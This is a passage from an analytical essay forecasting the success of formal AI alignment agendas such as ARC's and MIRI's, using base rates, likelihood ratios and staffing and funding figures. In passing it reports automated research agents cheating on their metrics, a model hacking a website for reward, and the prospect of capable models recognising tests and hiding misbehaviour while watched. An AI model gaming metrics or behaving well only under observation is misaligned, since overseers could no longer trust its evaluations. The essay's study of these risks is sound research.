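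At a width of 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The results for rare events matter more for safety. With enough compute for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about one in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for events a hundred times rarer.

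The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the basic method in 2022, but without two later corrections, its error doesn't shrink at all as the network gets wider. One correction accounts for a neuron being far more strongly correlated with itself than with other neurons. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the team discovered such details only because it had set out to beat sampling. This is good evidence for the feedback reply, because a clear target helped the team find a defect that had gone uncorrected while the goal was vague.

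A clear target is also easier to share with other researchers. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, and competitors don't need to agree with its views about alignment to enter.

The result has major limitations. The algorithm often takes longer than sampling on real hardware, because ARC hasn't optimized it. When Wu and colleagues used it to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The main limitation is that the algorithm relies on the weights being random. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm leaves those out. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the inductive step, and expects that step to be much harder.

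### Sound mathematics with an uncertain use

Someone could accept every theorem in the 2026 paper and still doubt that the paper will make AI safer. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes what the full plan requires.

| Part of the plan | State in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators that match or beat sampling | Solved for wide random networks, but the general principle still lacks a definition of "mechanistic" |
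| Turning the structure that training creates into explanations | No fully understood example beyond trivial ones |
| Handling real data instead of a bell curve | A set of bounded technical questions, with little work done |
| A mathematical definition of good behaviour to train towards | The most neglected part |
| Detecting good results that a model produced for the wrong reasons (optional) | No well-defined conjecture |

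ARC gets feedback on the first row from beating sampling, but that result cannot show whether these are the right five parts, or whether anyone will find a usable definition of good behaviour.

Matolcsi objected to the plan before the 2026 result. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he points out that some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words appear together in its training text. An explanation has to include such facts as assumptions, but if it also includes "the model behaves well when asked to" as an assumption, it is useless for detecting deception. He didn't know how to decide which assumptions to allow. Hilton, who works at ARC, argued at first that a more modest version of the programme could avoid the question, then decided that Matolcsi was basically right about any realistic use in alignment.

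In 2026 a researcher who had returned to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied under Matolcsi's essay that ARC's plan had become bolder and easier to falsify. ARC now intends to explain everything about a purely computational system, and to accept facts as given only when they come from outside data. For example, ARC should be able to predict how much losing a queen hurts a chess-playing network's chances more accurately than someone who plays out a set of games. If ARC fails at this, it can no longer blame facts that have no explanation. The researcher who set out ARC's five-part plan says that progress on concrete technical problems made the big picture clearer. This is some evidence that work on a stated problem can help people restate a larger one.

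Matolcsi reports that ARC's staff usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, and his own estimate was much lower. Christiano (2026), who has returned to run ARC, writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. For the plan to work, explanations of network behaviour must exist, which he thinks is very likely, and finding them must not be much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

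He supports both bets partly by appealing to history. He writes that in "essentially every case", people who met a surprising result in a computation eventually understood it. This claim needs a survivorship correction as much as the list of Turing and Shannon does. Mathematicians remember the surprises that somebody explained, along with a few famous mysteries, but have little reason to remember odd patterns that a graduate student studied for a month and dropped.

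Christiano also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, it has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. That would be an advantage over most earlier formalizers. Leibniz died without learning whether his universal language was possible, and MIRI's unanswered problems of 2014 are still mostly censored cases. An early, clear failure would free researchers to try another agenda, though it wouldn't make ARC's more likely to work.

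### What AI has done with stated problems

The strongest evidence about AI labour comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

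A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the hypothesis held that any method of solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of short logical conditions. OpenAI's refutation also came with a Lean proof. Anthropic had its own refutation, and *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

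In both cases people had already decided what to prove or refute, and a computer could check the answer. The refutation still taught researchers something about their choice of assumptions, because many other results relied on the hypothesis and have now lost that support. Solving a stated problem can therefore reveal that people were relying on the wrong statement, if that statement was precise enough to refute.

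A list of famous proofs includes only successes, so it can't show how often AI solves a stated problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* gives figures that include failures. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 (2.5%) of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the rate is out of date.

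The team could run that test only because people had prepared the questions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, collected them from scattered papers and letters, and worked out the most sensible version where Erdős had been ambiguous. The 353 were those that people had also written in formal logic before AI worked on them.

Alignment research now has a similar result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks. It repeated this process for up to two days. Chen and colleagues withheld a further benchmark from the agents.

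For every failure, the best-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

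That comparison favours the agents. The people submitted an idea and couldn't improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is more likely to be a lucky score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. Still, agents that cost about $4 an hour reduced all ten failures, and starting them from a human idea didn't help.

People had chosen the benchmarks, however. The agents' improvements generalized when they optimized several benchmarks that tested the same failure in different ways, but not when they optimized only one. The agents were good at improving a score, but whether a better score meant better behaviour depended on how well people had turned "deception" or "flattery" into measurements. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks existed for them, and contrast these failures with harder tasks such as getting a model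 to reveal what it knows.

### Judging which problem to work on

Evidence about choosing problems is weaker and less favourable to AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good safety proposals from poor ones. Experienced researchers scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident and saw a clear difference. The best model picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

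With only 92 pairs, 60% is less than two standard errors above chance. The same model reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so the gap may close. It hadn't closed by November 2026, when Sarah Wang's rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, found two newer models near chance and one below it.

People weren't very reliable either. Before the discussions, researchers' agreement with one another was only about 53%. The test also measures agreement with experts rather than whether the proposals would have worked, which nobody knows yet. All the proposals were for empirical research, so the test provides little direct evidence about choosing a mathematical definition, where experts may agree even less.

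More AI alignment research can make matters worse if nobody can judge it reliably. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AIs doing this research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe without intending to deceive them. On tasks that are hard to check, both people and AIs make mistakes that nobody notices. The forum version adds that the AIs' mistakes will be correlated, because they share weights and training data. A thousand studies by copies of one model may all repeat the same error, and someone who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

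Formal checking removes some mistakes, but not those in the specification itself. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) reports that agents sometimes cheated on their metrics. A commenter suggests having them work towards a specification in Lean, since the metric would then match the spirit of the task exactly. That is true only if the specification matches the spirit of the task. A comment on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives an example from aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when aircraft flew into the ground while the autopilot did exactly what its specification required. Engineers had verified that the automation met the specification, but outside researchers had to point out that pilots could misunderstand what mode it was in.

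Empirical feedback can also steer researchers away from ambitious formal goals. Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team would focus more on safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months, and less on fully explaining neural networks. A complete account had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were already helping to monitor models in use. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. The team's experience counts somewhat against ARC's hope of complete explanations, but not decisively, because ARC doesn't need people to be able to read the explanations.

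### Concept, theorem and application

A successful formalization has to get through three stages. Someone chooses the right concept, someone proves what is needed about it, and someone applies the result to a real system. If each chance assumes that the previous stage succeeded, then

chance of success = chance of right concept × chance of proof × chance of application

Suppose, for illustration, that the three chances are 20%, 30% and 50%, which gives a product of 3%. If AI raises the chance of a proof to 95%, the product rises to 9.5%. If AI also raises the chance of a successful application to 80%, the product is about 15%. Without better concepts, the first chance stays at 20%, so the product cannot exceed 20%.

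AI has clearly changed the proof stage. The historical rates at which mathematicians settled conjectures are now probably too low for precisely stated problems, though those rates already left out the work of stating the conjectures. Chen and colleagues' agents are good evidence that AI can help at the application stage where a failure can be measured, but they improved training methods and didn't apply any theorem. Nobody has yet applied ARC's theorem to a trained model.

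Choosing the concept has changed least, but faster proofs could help there too. If a proof that once took ten years takes a week, researchers can try many definitions and drop those that lead to absurd results. With ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 89%. But this helps only if people can recognise the right one, and the attempts probably wouldn't be fully independent if the same models and few researchers proposed all ten. Proofs can rule out a definition that has a loophole, such as ARC's first version of its principle, but not one that is consistent and useful yet leaves out what people cared about, such as Solomonoff induction.

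Joe Carlsmith (2025) is more optimistic. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he suggests using automated empirical researchers to improve how people evaluate research that is hard to check. For example, they could use questions with known answers to measure whether people judge an argument better after watching two AIs debate it. A commenter on the essay points out that training AI on experimental results and proofs may not make it good at conceptual work unless the skill happens to transfer. But the commenter also expects companies to want AI that can do such work, because ordinary science needs it too. Carlsmith's proposal seems the most promising way for feedback to reach the first stage, but the TASTE results suggest that feedback has not reached it yet.

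### Whether feedback from present models carries over

All this feedback comes from models that people can still control. A much stronger model might recognise a test and behave well until the test was over. AIcrowd, which runs ARC's contest, notes that a sufficiently capable system is unlikely to fall for "honey-pots", situations that tempt it to misbehave while people are watching. A better score could then mean either that the model had become more honest or that it had become better at hiding its misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues' results across a 4.7-fold increase in model size are reassuring only about small models.

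Christiano replies that the systems may change less than people expect. In 2016 he described the kind of AI he thought would transform the world, and he thinks the description fits AI in 2026 well. He expects the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller. In his view, a model that hacks a website to earn a reward in training and a model that tries to overthrow a government could be doing the same thing at different levels of ability.

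This is a good reason to think that present models exhibit the right problem, but a weaker reason to think that present solutions will keep working. Christiano puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. A commenter on his post objected that existing methods don't align even today's systems with what people intend. Christiano replied that today's systems won't take over and that developers could push the methods much harder. Both can be right, but if they are, the lack of any loss of control so far is weak evidence about whether AI systems do what people intend.

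Formal results face a different version of the objection. Wu and colleagues' theorem applies to random networks of any sufficient width, so it doesn't become less reliable as they get wider. It stops applying when training makes the weights non-random, which happens in small networks as well as large ones. ARC can therefore test the hardest part of its agenda without waiting for stronger AI. For example, it could test whether a trained chess network's weights can be used to predict how much worse the network does after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing the games.

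## Combining the corrected base rate with direct evidence about alignment

A supporter of formal work can accept the corrected base rate and still reject the forecast it gives. She might argue that studying alignment itself, including its theorems and failed attempts, provides much better evidence than a table of old conjectures, and that this direct evidence overrides the base rate. Direct evidence sometimes does. For example, a doctor who sees a tumour on a scan can rightly ignore how rare the disease is, because healthy people almost never have scans like that.

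Evidence about alignment has to meet the same condition. It overrides a low base rate only if it would be very surprising in a programme that was going to fail. The rule is

odds of success after the evidence = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio of the evidence

In the earlier example, the survivorship correction lowered a forecaster's estimate from 60% to 35%. Her odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, fell from 1.5 to 0.54. To get back to 60%, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5/0.54, or 2.8. If the correction had lowered her estimate to 10%, she would need a ratio of 13.5.

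| Starting estimate | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Ratio needed to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 17% (the ten-year figure for the whole field) | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 9 | 13.5 |
| 6% (the ten-year figure for formal work alone) | 16 | 23.5 |

A few good signs could justify a ratio of 2.8, but 13.5 would be hard to justify for a research programme that hasn't yet produced anything people can use.

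### Signs that failed programmes also showed

To judge the ratio, the forecaster has to check how often failed programmes showed the same sign, but supporters tend to look only at whether successful ones did.

Suppose 90% of successful formalizations and 60% of failed ones had elegant early theorems. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises her estimate from 35% to 45%. The founders' confidence is even weaker evidence. Leibniz and Hilbert were very confident, and if founders of failed programmes are confident as often as founders of successful ones, the ratio is 1 and her estimate doesn't change.

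A theorem that correctly predicts something new about a real system would be a better sign, because failed programmes rarely had one. If half of successful programmes had such a result at a comparable stage, and only 5% of failures did, the likelihood ratio is 10, and finding one would raise her estimate from 35% to 84%. She must also lower her estimate while the result is missing. Half of the successes and 95% of the failures would lack it, so the ratio is 0.53 and her estimate falls from 35% to 22%. The Alignment Research Center's theorem about random networks looks more like an elegant early theorem than a result of this kind. A comparable result about trained networks would be a stronger sign.

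These percentages are invented, because nobody has surveyed the failures. The failures that people remember would also be a poor sample. Hilbert's programme is famous partly because its early results were so good, and historians are unlikely to write about a programme that never proved anything interesting. If only 30% of all failures had elegant early theorems, the ratio would be 3 instead of 1.5, and a starting estimate of 35% would rise to 62%. In that case, survivorship bias makes the evidence for a new programme look weaker than it is. But a forecaster who believes in so many undistinguished failures should have started with a lower estimate. If she started at 10%, a ratio of 3 would raise her estimate only to 25%.

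### Evidence counted twice

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgement and decision-making. After about a year, they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and their private guesses of how long a full draft would take centred on two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox realised that about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He ranked Kahneman's team slightly below average. They finished eight years later, and nobody used the book.

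Fox's 40% failure rate was for teams that had got equally far, so the finished chapters were not a reason to lower it. The only new evidence was his ranking of the team, which made the forecast worse.

Double counting has a large effect because likelihood ratios multiply. Evidence with a ratio of 3 raises an estimate from 10% to 25%, and using it again raises it to 50%. Evidence about alignment is easy to double count. A forecaster who bases her estimate on the results of MIRI's 2014 agenda has already counted logical induction as a success, so she can't count it again as evidence that the agenda is promising.

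Evidence can also overlap without being identical. If a beautiful theorem persuades three researchers that a research programme will work, their endorsements add little evidence beyond the theorem itself. She should ask how much more likely those endorsements would be if the programme were to succeed than if it produced the same theorem but failed. The difference may be very small.

### Researchers who chose their field

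Expert opinion can also mislead because experts choose what to work on. Suppose 100 mathematicians read a formal agenda. Their estimates of its chance of success average 10%, but ten of them put it above 40%, and those ten take jobs working on it. Someone who then surveys the people working on the agenda, because they know it best, will get estimates above 40%. The result would be similar whether two readers had joined or fifty. The share of readers who joined is informative, but people rarely know how many read the agenda and decided not to join.

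People also enter alignment research because they are worried about AI. Those who think AI will probably be safe by default have less reason to work on the problem, so the field as a whole may overestimate its difficulty. Both kinds of selection can affect the same researcher, who may be too pessimistic about alignment in general and too optimistic about the agenda she joined.

Kokotajlo gives a related example in *Taboo "Outside View"*. A forecaster notices that his community attracts people who think AI is a big deal, partly because they expect it soon, so he moves his own predicted date later. Kokotajlo doesn't want this kind of correction called the outside view, because the forecaster picks its size by intuition.

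Estimates are stronger evidence when they run against the bias that selection would produce. ARC's staff usually gave their most ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, which is low for people who had chosen to work on them. But some of them may have joined believing that a 10% chance was good enough, in which case the figure would reflect the odds they were willing to accept more than their candour.

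### When base rates beat knowledge of the case

The psychological case for using base rates is that people neglect them. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique, and so become too optimistic about their plans. Fox, for example, knew the history of the other teams but still guessed about two years, like everyone else. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the base-rate forecast for the textbook a fluke, however, and rests his argument for base rates on more general grounds.

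For *Uniqueness Bias* (2024), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 IT projects to score how unique their project was from one to ten. Each extra point was associated with about five percentage points more cost overrun. The risk of an overrun of at least 76% was 37% at the top of the scale and 1% at the bottom. The researchers found precedents for all 59 projects that scored seven or more. One manager at a logistics company considered his project absolutely unique because it was the first installation of a software package in the Czech Republic, although the company was already running the same package at nearly 1,000 other sites.

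The managers gave their scores after the projects had ended, so some may have called a project unique because it had gone badly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think this is the less likely explanation but can't rule it out. They found no significant relationship between perceived uniqueness and delays or benefits, for which they had less data. They also included only completed projects, so the study lacks the abandoned ones that a correction for survivorship bias would need. Nor does the study compare two ways of forecasting, and a manager who refuses to learn from similar projects may do worse for reasons that have little to do with his forecast.

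Forecasting tournaments provide a more direct test. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned some volunteers to receive training before predicting political and economic events. The training took less than an hour and covered base rates, among other things. It improved accuracy by 6–11% in each of four tournaments, but Chang and colleagues couldn't tell which part had helped.

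Weak evidence suggests that base rates mattered. Trained forecasters recorded which lessons they used for each prediction. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), predictions that used comparison classes (reference classes) had an average Brier score of 0.17, while those that used the next-best lesson averaged 0.26. A Brier score measures the squared error of a probability, so lower is better. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always gave the right answer a probability of about 71% would score 0.17, and someone who always gave it about 64% would score 0.26. But the forecasters chose which lesson to use, and questions with an obvious comparison class may be easier.

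The questions were mostly about events within a year. In earlier research by Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. This is a reason for caution about all long-range forecasts, including those based on detailed knowledge of the case. Tetlock, like Kahneman, advises starting from the base rate and then adjusting for the details, which is an informal version of the odds rule.

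### Four precedents are analogies

Tournament forecasters could often find dozens of similar cases, but nobody can observe dozens of civilisations that tried to align AI. Kokotajlo distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which has fewer cases and looser similarities. By his standard, Turing, Kolmogorov, Shannon and Pearl are four analogies. He also quotes someone who claimed that forecasters must use the outside view to predict the arrival of AGI because nobody has seen it happen. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, because the outside view works best when there are many past cases.

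Flyvbjerg takes nearly the opposite view. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) answers forecasters who said that their railway was unique. Railways differ physically, but they very often cost more and carry fewer passengers than planned, and a statistical forecast needs only that similarity in results. This argument is convincing for railways because researchers have recorded the results of so many. It doesn't apply to formalization, where no comparable record shows that the results are similar.

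A loose comparison can still set a limit on an estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe how Sweden estimated the risk that decommissioning its nuclear power stations would cost more than expected. No country had carried out a planned decommissioning of a whole fleet, yet the consultants estimated a lower risk than is usual for roads and railways. A Swedish official thought this absurd, since people have been building roads for centuries. He proposed using the transport figures as a minimum, and the government adopted the idea.

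The 19% chance per doubling estimated from conjectures can also serve as an upper limit, because it leaves out the work of stating the problem. The AI proofs of 2026 have weakened this limit.

*The Uniqueness Trap* (2025) recommends breaking projects without a good precedent into parts that have one. For formal alignment work, the parts would be the concept, the proofs and the application. Conjectures are a reasonable reference class for the proofs. A forecaster most needs a reference class for choosing the concept, but there is no good one for that stage.

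Uncertainty about the base rate doesn't make the direct evidence any stronger. The earlier forecaster's 35% came from thinking that the true rate was equally likely to be 10% or 60%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.8 would raise 10% to 24% and 60% to 81%. It would also raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 64%, because programmes show good signs more often when more of them succeed. The weighted average is 60%, the same result she would get by starting from a firm 35%, but her doubt about the base rate leaves her with a range of 24% to 81%.

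### What MIRI's critic and Soares disagreed about

The grant-maker who compared MIRI's research to basic science in 2017 also quantified his doubts about the institute's attempt to give a complete and principled description of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions.

He gave about a 25% chance that this theory would apply to advanced AI. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a real one. His main example was AIXI, a mathematical agent that uses Solomonoff induction to predict the world and then chooses the best plan. AIXI is very close to what MIRI was looking for, but he didn't think it had been applicable to real systems. Two accomplished researchers had told him, however, that it inspired their work.

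He then lowered his estimate to about 20%, because fewer AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work than he would have expected if it were very promising. He recognized a weakness in this argument, since he thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few philosophers had taken it up. If good work by MIRI lacks advocates about as often as bad work does, the lack of advocates is poor evidence that the work is bad. He still gave the lack of advocates some weight, because he had independent reasons to admire the decision theory and none to admire the rest of MIRI's work.

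Finally, he halved the figure to 10%, because other research might make the theory unnecessary. He was most hopeful about training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still favoured funding some of MIRI's theoretical work.

The 20% and the 10% are both estimates of the chance that MIRI's theory would help if MIRI finished it, so a forecaster still has to multiply them by the chance that MIRI will finish it.

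Soares replied that AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He also pointed to the usefulness of Bayes's and Pearl's work in AI as a sign that there is a basic theory of AI to be found. He compared mistakes in the early design of an AI to a choice programmers made in the early 1970s about how the C language marks the end of text, which still causes security holes.

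His point about AIXI is fair, and it makes AIXI a weaker precedent for failure. The argument from Bayes and Pearl is less persuasive. Pearl was already on Soares's list of precedents, so a forecaster who took her base rate from that history has already counted him. Probability theory is useful in nearly every science, and would probably be useful in AI whether or not a theory of ideal agents ever applied to a real system. The likelihood ratio for the question they disagreed about is therefore not far above 1. The comparison with C shows that early mistakes can have serious consequences, which is a reason to want a theory but not evidence that this one would prevent them.

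### Which arguments later events supported

Much of the grant-maker's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look unlike the machine learning of 2017. But developers still build neural networks and adjust them by training, as they did in 2017, and they now train them on human text and judgements, which is roughly the approach he preferred. The formal theory of ideal agents has played no visible part in building them. Even *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), which is optimistic about theory, says that theory "plays little role" in the field's day-to-day practice.

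The same paper supports Soares's broader claim that AI has a basic theory to find. Simon and colleagues point to simplified networks whose training people can solve exactly, to the simpler behaviour of networks as they become infinitely wide, and to laws that relate performance to the amount of data and computing power. Some of this is already useful, since developers can tune the settings of a small model and carry them over to a large one. This practical use is better evidence than the paper's confident title. Simon and colleagues are a selected group, because they are optimists writing about their own field, and their title is no better a sign than Leibniz's confidence was.

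But this theory isn't the kind MIRI wanted. Simon and colleagues compare it to mechanics in physics. It describes how networks change during training and aims for accurate average-case predictions more than worst-case guarantees. They also expect the theory to come after the technology, as thermodynamics came after the steam engine, whereas in Soares's account of Turing the theory came first.

Other researchers have used MIRI's concepts too. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extended AIXI to agents that treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions. They relied on reflective oracles, a MIRI construction that lets ideal agents reason about others as powerful as themselves. Two identical copies of such an agent can cooperate in situations where both would defect under standard game theory, because each expects the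 other to choose as it does. Most of the team worked at Google, and the team included Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI. This answers part of the complaint about missing advocates.

Meulemans and colleagues suggest their agents as an idealized model of present AI agents, which also predict both their own observations and actions. Nobody has yet used the model to make a real system safer. MIRI's version of AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, which *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a serious limitation. The grant-maker had a similar worry, that nobody would find practical approximations that kept the theory's good properties.

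MIRI's later decisions are harder to interpret. The limited progress reported in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) concerned its newer research, so the end of its Agent Foundations team in 2024 is more relevant. In the discussion of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), someone writing from MIRI's side explained that its leaders didn't have enough "aggregate hope" in that work to keep supporting it, though the writer was glad that it existed. The leaders had strong reasons to be optimistic about the theory, so their loss of hope is more informative than an outsider's doubts. The earlier *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reports Soares's stronger view that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter.

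An employee, speaking personally in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called the team's work a clear success at the time and said its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The Google paper partly supports this. But the grant-maker asked whether the theory would help people build aligned AI, and a theory can influence discussions for decades without doing that.

A rough calculation shows how far these events might move his 20% estimate. Suppose he had thought advanced AI was equally likely to resemble the machine learning of 2017 or not, and had given the theory an 8% chance of helping if the resemblance held and 32% if it didn't. Learning that it held would lower his estimate from 20% to 8%. Suppose also that outside researchers build on 60% of theories that eventually help and 40% of those that never do. The Google paper would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5,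 which would raise his estimate to about 12%.

That figure still assumes that someone finishes the theory. If the forecaster gives MIRI's theory the same 35% she gives formalizations in general, the chance that it is finished and helps is about 4%, or 2% if she halves it, as he did, to allow for other research. She can multiply the two chances only if her 35% is the rate of mathematical success. If it counts only formalizations that proved useful in practice, it already allows for theories that nobody could apply, and she would be counting that risk twice.

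## How a lower estimate changes the split between formal and empirical work

A funder can't decide how much to spend on a formal theory from its roughly 4% chance of success alone. The right amount could be a tenth of the alignment budget or almost none, depending on how much good the theory would do if it succeeded and what the same money would achieve in empirical work.

### Papers, staff and money

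The leading machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety research, based on their titles and abstracts. Of these, 657 (28%) were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and 27 (1.2%) were about agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents.

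Conference papers are a poor measure of formal work, because much of it appears in reports, preprints and forum posts. The language model also could assign only one topic to each paper, so it may have put some papers with theorems under other topics. Some empirical agendas look just as small by this measure. For example, only nine of the papers were about AI control, the study of how people could safely use an AI that was trying to cause harm.

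Staff numbers avoid some of these problems. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates how many people worked full time on technical safety at each organisation, mostly from team pages, LinkedIn and published research. The estimates for organisations still active in 2025 total 604 people.

| Category | Full-time staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| Other theoretical research | 4 |
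| Provably safe AI | 1 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations of AI models | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Mixed, mostly empirical research | 190 |
| Everything else | 97 |

The three formal categories had 13 people, or about 2% of the total. The true share could be higher, because McAleese put Timaeus and Simplex, two groups that do a lot of mathematical theory, under interpretability. Moving their ten people would raise the formal share to almost 4%. The share could also be lower, because the numbers for the big AI companies look too small. Arb Research estimated in its third annual review of technical AI safety that more than 500 people across the industry work "in some sense" on improving models' behaviour by adjusting their outputs. Adding all of them would lower the formal share to about 1%.

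Funding is harder to divide between formal and empirical work, because most of the large programmes pay for both. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs one such fund, the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund had £27m and chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. Its call for proposals, reposted in My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, listed research areas from most theoretical to most empirical, from cryptography and complexity theory through interpretability to benchmarks and training methods. Applications have since closed, and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

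Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59m into a more mathematical programme, Safeguarded AI, but its purpose has changed. The original plan was to build support for deploying powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that could verify mathematical guarantees of safety. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18m competition to develop specialised AI for this because David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected ordinary AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway, as he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

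ARIA moved the £18m to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also shifted its focus from gatekeepers to making society more resilient because, Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Through a £20m call that is still open, ARIA pays small teams to write security software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate team then tries to break (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*, 2026). Vanessa Kosoy's project on learning-theoretic AI safety was closer to the formal agenda in alignment, but ARIA's *Funded projects* lists it as closed. Counting the whole £59m as money for alignment theory would greatly overstate that funding, since a proof that a firewall is secure doesn't guarantee anything about how an AI behaves.

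The largest new source of money for theory is private. In June 2026, researchers from UK AISI and Timaeus founded Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to combine alignment theory with experiments and automate much of the research. In July, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) granted it up to $160m. Of this, $52m depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as quoted in Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

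Resolution wants to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. If it reached 60 and half of them did formal work, the share of the field's staff doing such work would rise from about 2% to about 6.5%, assuming nothing else changed.

### The share formula

Suppose a funder divides her budget between formal and empirical work, and each has logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling of spending adds the same expected value. Cotton-Barratt considers this a reasonable approximation when people are very unsure how hard a problem is. As a rough test, he suggests that no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than a 30% chance of containing the true value. If x is the amount spent on an agenda, the expected value of the whole budget is, apart from a constant,

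a_formal · ln(x_formal) + a_empirical · ln(x_empirical)

Each coefficient a is the agenda's value (how much good its success would do) times its tractability. The next pound spent on an agenda adds a/x, so it adds less as spending grows. As long as the next pound would do more good in one agenda than in the other, the funder should move money there. She should stop when a_formal/x_formal equals a_empirical/x_empirical, which happens when

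best share for formal work = a_formal / (a_formal + a_empirical)

With coefficients of 1 for formal work and 3 for empirical work, the best share for formal work is 25%. If she then realises that she forgot the failed formalizations, and divides the formal coefficient by four, the share falls to 0.25/3.25, or 7.7%. Six recovered failures reduced α by about the same factor in the historian's example. If she then realises that she also judged empirical work by its successes, and halves that coefficient, the formal share rises to 0.25/1.75, or 14.3%. If she had divided both coefficients by four, the share would have stayed at 25%.

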